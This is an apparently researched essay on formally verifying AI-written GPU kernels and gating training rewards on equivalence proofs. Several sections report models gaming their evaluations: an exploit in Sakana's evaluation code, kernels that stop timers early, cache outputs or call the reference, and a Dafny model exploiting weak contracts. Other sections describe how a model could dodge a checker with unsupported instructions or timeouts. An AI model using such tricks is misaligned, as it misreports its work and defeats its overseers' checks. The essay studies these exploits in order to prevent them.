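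RESOLVE can also handle code that Kuiper alone cannot, including three fast kernels written in CUTLASS, Gluon and Triton. But its first step only tests for races and does not prove that a kernel has none. When the team inserted synchronization errors into kernels, the test caught 92 of 143. Of the 51 it missed, 28 were races that never changed the result, three were in code that never ran, and 20 were conflicts within a single warp, where RESOLVE cannot delay one thread relative to another.

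### How language models change the cost of proofs

Proofs have traditionally taken much more work than the code they cover. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, verifying the system again took about a person-year.

Donaldson thinks the best models of late 2025, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, are much better at writing proofs than earlier models. With AI, he completed a sizeable Lean proof although he had never used Lean before. A proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so a model's mistakes waste time but cannot cause the checker to accept a false theorem. Models may also be able to repair proofs after the code changes. Donaldson is less optimistic about fully automatic verification, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system can reach.

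The GPU results are consistent with this view, but they do not show how much of the progress came from better models. ProofWright proved equivalence for 14 of the 100 level 1 tasks in November 2025, and Martínez and Sorensen reported functional proofs for all of them in June 2026. But the agents in the later work could choose simple kernels, write them in a language designed for proofs, and build on components that people had helped design.

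The Keystone project is a larger test, in which Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland aim to build verified software for running language models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds the project, which started only recently. The specification is unusually clear, because the next token depends on the model's weights and the earlier tokens through a precise mathematical function. The difficult part is proving that a fast implementation, which uses a paged cache and processes many requests together, computes that function.

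### Errors in the specification or the machine model

A proof checker cannot detect that a specification describes the wrong function. A specification can also be too weak. If it only requires memory safety, two kernels can satisfy it and compute different results. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore ask for specifications that determine one real-number output for each input, and they inspected the ones for KernelBench by hand. Checking specifications is easier than reviewing kernels, because specifications are short and many kernels can share one. *LARK* (2026), which uses Lean to verify kernels written by language models, tests its specifications against PyTorch on random inputs and reports the results as evidence, not proof, that the specifications are correct.

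The model of the GPU can be wrong too. CUDA has no official formal semantics, so Martínez and colleagues based their semantics on the documentation and earlier research. Kuiper cannot yet express the rule that threads must meet at the same barrier instruction. It treats an if-statement with a barrier in each branch like a single barrier, although the two are not equivalent on a GPU. It also does not prove that a kernel is free of deadlock.

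Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, Koska and colleagues allow more possible executions. This may prevent them from proving that a correct kernel is correct, but it does not help a wrong one pass. Rules that allowed too few executions could let a wrong kernel pass. If they accidentally excluded every execution, the statement that all executions give the right result would be true of any kernel, including a wrong one. The team therefore also proves, for each kernel, that at least one finished execution exists.

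This does not show that the model includes everything a real GPU can do. The proofs also assume that NVIDIA's compiler is correct and that the kernel has no undefined behavior. Koska and colleagues explain why the absence of undefined behavior is hard to prove. In one example, a thread reaches an undefined operation only if it reads a 1, and it cannot read a 1 if every thread stops at its first undefined operation. But the compiler may move a later write ahead of that read, and another thread can then respond to the write by supplying the 1.

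## Using a checker's verdict to gate a speed reward

Published reward functions for GPU kernels give credit for speed only if the kernel passes a set of tests. An equivalence checker could replace or supplement those tests. It would slow training, and the reward function would need a rule for kernels that the checker can prove neither equivalent nor inequivalent to the reference.

### How current rewards combine correctness and speed

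*AMDKernelVault* trains Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. Its reward is the sum of three terms, where s is the speedup:

```
0.4                           if the kernel compiles
1.0                           if it passes the tests
min(0.375 * (log2 s)^2, 1.5)  if it passes and s is at least 1
```

A kernel that compiles but fails the tests earns a reward of 0.4. A kernel that passes earns 1.4 if it is no faster than the reference, 1.775 if it is twice as fast, and 2.9 if it is at least four times as fast. The cap at 2.9 limits how much an unreliable timing can inflate the reward.

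The training process samples several candidates for the same task and compares each candidate's reward with the average. It makes candidates that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The 0.4 for compiling helps at the start, when most candidates fail, because the model would learn nothing from the comparison if they all earned 0.

These tests are the only check on correctness. A wrong kernel that passes them and runs four times as fast receives a reward of 2.9, about twice that of a correct kernel with no speedup.

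Other rewards have different formulas but also rely on tests. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) gives zero reward if any test fails. Otherwise the reward rises smoothly towards 1 with the kernel's speed. A kernel that matches the speed of PyTorch's compiler gets 0.55, and one twice as fast gets 0.77. The reward in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) grows with the logarithm of the speedup, up to a factor of 16.

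A flaw in the test harness can also distort the results of a search that doesn't train a model. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make PyTorch code 10 to 100 times as fast. The system combined language models with evolutionary optimization, which repeatedly varies the programs that score best. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to a copy of the statement in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a reader who tested the kernels helped uncover the problem.

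Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a related trick that models have used, in which a kernel does nothing and benefits from results left in reused memory.

### A reward that required proofs for CPU code

No published training run appears to pay for GPU speed only after an equivalence proof. The closest precedent is for CPU code. Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to optimize short functions in LLVM's intermediate language. Alive2, the LLVM checker, decided whether each result was correct. In the last stage of training, the reward for an estimated speedup u was:

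```
0                               if Alive2 found no proof, or u <= 1
min(1, (u - 1) / (U - 1))^g     otherwise
```

The reward stops growing at a speedup of U, and the exponent g is greater than 1, which favors large speedups. Since u must be greater than 1, a model gets no reward for copying its input. Before training, Alive2 verified 73.2% of the model's outputs, but more than three quarters of these were copies.

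Alive2 verified 89.9% of the 4,386 outputs generated after training, and only 1.5% of all outputs were copies. The estimated speedup over unoptimized code was 2.30x, close to the 2.39x of LLVM's handwritten optimizer. Whenever a proof failed, the evaluation used the unoptimized code instead.

Fang and colleagues could not start with the speed reward, because most candidates failed the check and direct training often collapsed as a result. They first trained the model on LLVM's own solutions and Alive2's error messages, then rewarded proved correctness, and added the speed reward last. A proof requirement for GPU kernels would probably also need to be introduced in stages.

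Alive2 was inconclusive on about 1.5% of outputs both before and after training, so the model did not drift towards code that Alive2 could not decide. But the task suited the checker, because the training set contained only functions for which Alive2 could verify LLVM's own optimization. The team also estimated speed by adding up instruction costs, so the model could not gain by manipulating a timer.

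### What the proofs would cost

Suppose a training run has 200 steps and samples eight candidates for each of 64 tasks at every step, for a total of 102,400 candidates. Checking them all would take 5,120 machine-hours at three minutes each, or about 171 at six seconds each. Runs of this size are realistic, since a study of verified programming described below used an estimated 199,662 verifier calls.

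Three minutes is close to ProofWright's average for a proof of memory safety, and to Volta's time for FlashAttention. Six seconds is the average that Vu and Tan report for Racer on 40 equivalent kernels. These figures are only a rough guide:

- ProofWright's time includes a language model's work on the annotations, and does not cover equivalence.
- Volta checked only one block of each kernel.
- Racer's average covers kernels that it could prove equivalent. Candidates that run into a time limit cost much more.

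Timeouts can account for most of the total checking time. Biberstein and colleagues allowed Dirigo up to six minutes per program, and about 17% of programs timed out. If the same share of the 102,400 candidates timed out, those runs alone would take about 1,720 hours, ten times the 171 hours above.

Checking candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total processor time. With 512 processors, each step could check all its candidates at once, but it would still have to wait for the slowest check. If at least one candidate per step reached a six-minute limit, the checks would add 20 hours to the run. Training could continue on other candidates in the meantime, but it would then learn from slightly outdated samples.

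Most candidates do not need a proof, because they fail the tests or are too slow to earn a speed reward. After Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5, it beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8% of tasks in a single attempt. If the same share of candidates needed a proof, and each proof took three minutes, total proof time would fall from 5,120 hours to about 1,120.

Tehrani and colleagues also store test results and reuse them when a new kernel differs from an earlier one only in comments or formatting. Over three weeks, this happened for about 16% of kernels and saved 227.6 hours of testing. An equivalence checker could reuse its verdict when two candidates compile to the same PTX and have the same launch settings and reference.

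### What to pay for an unknown verdict

Racer left about a fifth of its kernels without a result, and Dirigo left 44%, so a reward needs a rule for such cases. The table compares two rules on four hypothetical candidates for the same task, all of which pass the tests. The last two columns show only the speed term of the AMDKernelVault formula.

| Candidate | Speedup | Verdict | "Unknown" earns nothing | "Unknown" falls back on tests |
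|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, uses supported instructions | 2 | Equivalent | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Correct, uses a fast unsupported instruction | 3 | Unknown | 0 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, uses supported instructions | 4 | Inequivalent | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in the same way, with an unsupported instruction added | 4 | Unknown | 0 | 1.5 |

If an unknown verdict earns nothing, training doesn't reward hiding mistakes from the checker, but it also makes the second candidate, the correct kernel with the fast instruction, less likely. That kernel earns zero, like the two wrong ones, while the average reward is about 0.09. The loss of speed can be large. With Volta as the checker, the model would learn to avoid asynchronous copies and atomic operations, although the fastest recent kernels depend on asynchronous hardware.

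If the reward falls back on tests, the wrong kernel in the last row earns the most. The average reward is now about 0.70, so training makes even the proved kernel in the first row less likely. The model can learn to add an unsupported instruction to any shortcut that passes the tests. It could also learn to cause timeouts, for example with a long product of sums that the checker has to multiply out. The refusal rates of Racer and Dirigo come from code that wasn't optimized to avoid a checker, so the rate could rise well above 44% during training.

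Reducing the reward for unknown verdicts does not solve the problem. The second and fourth candidates have the same verdict, so if the reduction depends only on the verdict, the faster, wrong kernel still gets the higher reward.

Developers could instead choose the rule for each task before training begins. If the checker can prove at least one fast solution to a task, an unknown verdict on that task gets no reward. If the checker can't prove any, they leave the task out or use tests for all its candidates. The model then can't switch to a weaker check by changing its code. Fang and colleagues selected training functions in a similar way. The drawbacks are that developers must find a provable solution for each task and that the range of tasks is narrower.

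Running SentryWard alongside Volta would leave fewer correct kernels unrewarded, because SentryWard handles asynchronous operations that Volta does not. Developers could also record which instructions cause the most unknown verdicts and add support for those first.

### Exploits that survive a proof

**Unchecked sizes.** A proof for small tensors takes less work than one for large tensors, so developers may be tempted to prove a kernel at one size and time it at another. A candidate could then do the full computation at the small size and skip most of it at the large one. The proof and the timing therefore have to use the same sizes. Even then, the kernel may fail at sizes that users need later. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* examines 2,638 kernels from the training data of *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for kernels, and finds that 420 fail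 at new shapes. Proving each kernel at five sizes takes at least five times as much work as proving it at one. A proof for all sizes avoids this repetition but usually takes far more work per kernel.

**Precision and overflow.** Under the real-number model, a candidate can save time by omitting the step that protects softmax from overflow, or by keeping a long sum in 16 bits. It can also mishandle NaN, which has no counterpart among the real numbers. C's `fmaxf` returns 0 for the larger of NaN and 0, so a ReLU kernel that uses it turns NaN into 0 and hides errors from earlier steps of the computation. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Of the 2,638 kernels, 868 returned ordinary numbers where the reference returned NaN or infinity, and one normalization kernel returned NaN for an ordinary input of a million. Testing numerically for such errors takes a few extra GPU runs per candidate.

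**Weak references.** Some KernelBench tasks could be solved without real computation, for example by filling the output with a constant. Suppose a reference subtracts the average of a list from each number in it, then returns the average of the result. The answer is always 0 over the reals, so a candidate that just returns 0 is equivalent and extremely fast. Tehrani and colleagues removed such tasks. Removing them takes human review, which can start with the tasks that show unusually large speedups.

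**Errors in the checker.** A checker bug that affects one proof in a million may never affect an ordinary user, but training with a reward can lead a model to trigger it repeatedly. Developers can test the checker on programs with known mistakes before training. The contract-grade verifier comes with 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that stores old answers and one that works at only one shape. Adding a second, independent checker gives stronger protection, but it roughly doubles the work of checking and leaves more correct kernels without a proof.

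An equivalence check does not cover how speed is measured. *MusaCoder* mentions candidates that use asynchronous execution so that the timer stops before the GPU has finished. A candidate could also store its last input and output, and return the stored output when the same input comes again. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, checking whether the input has repeated takes about 34 million comparisons, while multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiply-and-add steps. Every answer would be correct, but a harness that repeats one input 100 times would mostly time the comparisons. If the storage logic is in the surrounding Python code, a checker that reads only the kernel's PTX would not detect it.

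The harness can prevent this by using new data for each timed run and waiting for all GPU work to finish. AMDKernelVault also clears the GPU's L2 cache before each timed run and uses the median time. These measures make timing take longer, but capping the speed reward adds almost no time.

The harness also has to time the program that the checker examined. Dirigo runs each program several times and records which PyTorch operations and kernels it launches. A candidate's surrounding code could detect the recording, launch a correct kernel while being recorded, and launch a different one during timing. To rule this out, the harness could save the recorded launches and time those instead of running the candidate's code again.

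Tehrani and colleagues found six ways in which models appeared to write a kernel but left the real work to existing code. One candidate called PyTorch's own operation and then passed the result through a kernel that only copied it. Another defined a kernel but never used it. Such programs can still be equivalent to the reference. To detect them, the team checks whether each program can reach its kernel, then asks GPT-5 to review the code of those that pass, which adds a model call for each.

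*Dr. Kernel* describes a milder form called "lazy optimization", in which the model replaces only a trivial part of the computation. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the goal. If developers only want faster correct programs, they can reward the measured speedup alone, and code that merely calls the reference gets no reward. If they want the model to learn to write kernels, they need a separate check for that.

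### Two training runs with strict checkers

The contract-grade verifier consists of twelve kinds of tests, which are much stricter than the usual comparison but are not proofs. It was used to train a model by reinforcement learning. Code that did not compile earned 0, code that failed a test earned 0.1, and code that passed everything earned between 0.5 and 4.0, depending on its speed.

The model made 320 attempts to edit the source code of a kernel:

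| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The edit did not fit the existing source code | 208 |
| Passed every test but was no faster | 52 |
| Failed the correctness tests | 37 |
| Failed during execution | 19 |
| Failed for reasons unrelated to the edit | 4 |

The verifier accepted no edit known to be wrong, but the best edit ran at only 0.183 times the speed of the original. This is weak evidence that strict tests resist exploitation, because the model wasn't capable enough to challenge them much. It usually failed to reproduce the lines its edits were meant to replace. The tests also determined which edits counted as correct.

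The same team had more success when the model could change only launch settings that do not affect the result. On long sequences, the model found settings that ran 1.167 times as fast as the default, though a simple handwritten rule found the same ones. This restriction removes the need to prove each candidate correct, but it also rules out new algorithms.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, optimized more strongly against a real verifier by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. In this language, a contract states what each method must do, and a solver-based verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and a program that only compiled earned 0.1. A separate check gave 0 to candidates that changed the contract or switched off verification.

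| Point in training | Reward on training tasks | Reward on 265 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The drop at the end, while the training reward was still rising, is a sign of overfitting. Even the earlier gains did not always mean the model had solved the tasks. Tan inspected a few outputs at each stage and found the model was exploiting weak contracts. One task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another contract contained a function that calculated the area of a farm, and the model simply called it. Both programs satisfied the contracts as written, so the verifier correctly accepted them.

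Tan then used a language model to select tasks with better contracts, keeping 1,149 of 2,334. On this harder set, the reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. In a later experiment, the model could revise its code after seeing the verifier's error messages, and its success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Equivalence checking avoids the cowbell problem because a reference program normally specifies an exact output for each input. A candidate that always returns 0 would pass only if the reference always returned 0. But the farm problem has a direct counterpart, since a candidate can call the reference instead of replacing it.

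### Combining tests, refutation and proofs

Even if tests come before proofs, as in the superoptimizer STOKE, developers have to decide how much checking to do during training and how much to leave until the end. The table uses the earlier example of 102,400 candidates, three minutes per proof, and 21.8% of candidates that are both correct and faster according to the tests:

| Design | Checker time | Main weakness |
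|---|---|---|
| Proof for every candidate | 5,120 hours | Spends most of the time on candidates that earn nothing for speed |
| Tests, then a proof for each faster candidate | About 1,120 hours | Correct kernels without a proof go unrewarded |
| Tests, then up to two minutes of searching for a counterexample | At most about 740 hours | Rewards wrong kernels if the search misses the mistake |
| Tests during training, proofs for 1,000 final kernels | 50 hours | Training can still teach the model to exploit the tests |

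The second design gives the strongest protection for the compute it uses. A version that uses less compute would start with the fastest candidate for each task in each step and try the next fastest only if the proof failed. If the first proof always succeeded, this would take 640 hours.

The third design suits a tool like Dirigo, which found nearly all its bugs within two minutes. Checking only a few output locations may be enough to keep the average reward for large shortcuts low. Suppose a kernel's running time is proportional to the number of outputs it computes, and the checker examines five random locations. A kernel that skips half the outputs runs twice as fast, but it escapes detection only 3% of the time, when all five locations fall in the half it computes. A kernel that skips a tenth escapes detection 59% of the time, but its speedup of 1.11 earns less than 0.01 under the AMDKernelVault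 formula. Whatever share of the outputs a kernel skips, its average speed reward stays below 0.02, compared with 0.375 for a correct kernel that is twice as fast.

The locations have to be random, because a model could otherwise learn to write code that is correct only at the locations Dirigo normally checks first. The calculation also assumes that the checker reaches a verdict at each location. If a candidate with an unsupported instruction skipped the search and still received the reward, training would again encourage the model to write code that can't be checked.

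The last design protects users but not the training process. If the model learns to exploit the tests, the final proofs will reject much of its work, and the computing time used for training will have gone into teaching it the wrong skill. But developers can allow much more time for a final proof than for one during training, so they can try a slower tool where a fast one fails. For LLVM code, they could try Alive2 first and then Trivet, the tool by Liao and colleagues.

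A system can also continue checking after release. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) divides the checking between the compiler and the running program, because symbolic verification alone covers too few of a language model's optimizations. For a GPU kernel, the program could use the fast version only for tensor sizes and memory layouts that a proof covers, and run the reference otherwise. This makes a proof for fixed sizes safer to use, but the program has to keep both versions and check the sizes and layout before each launch.
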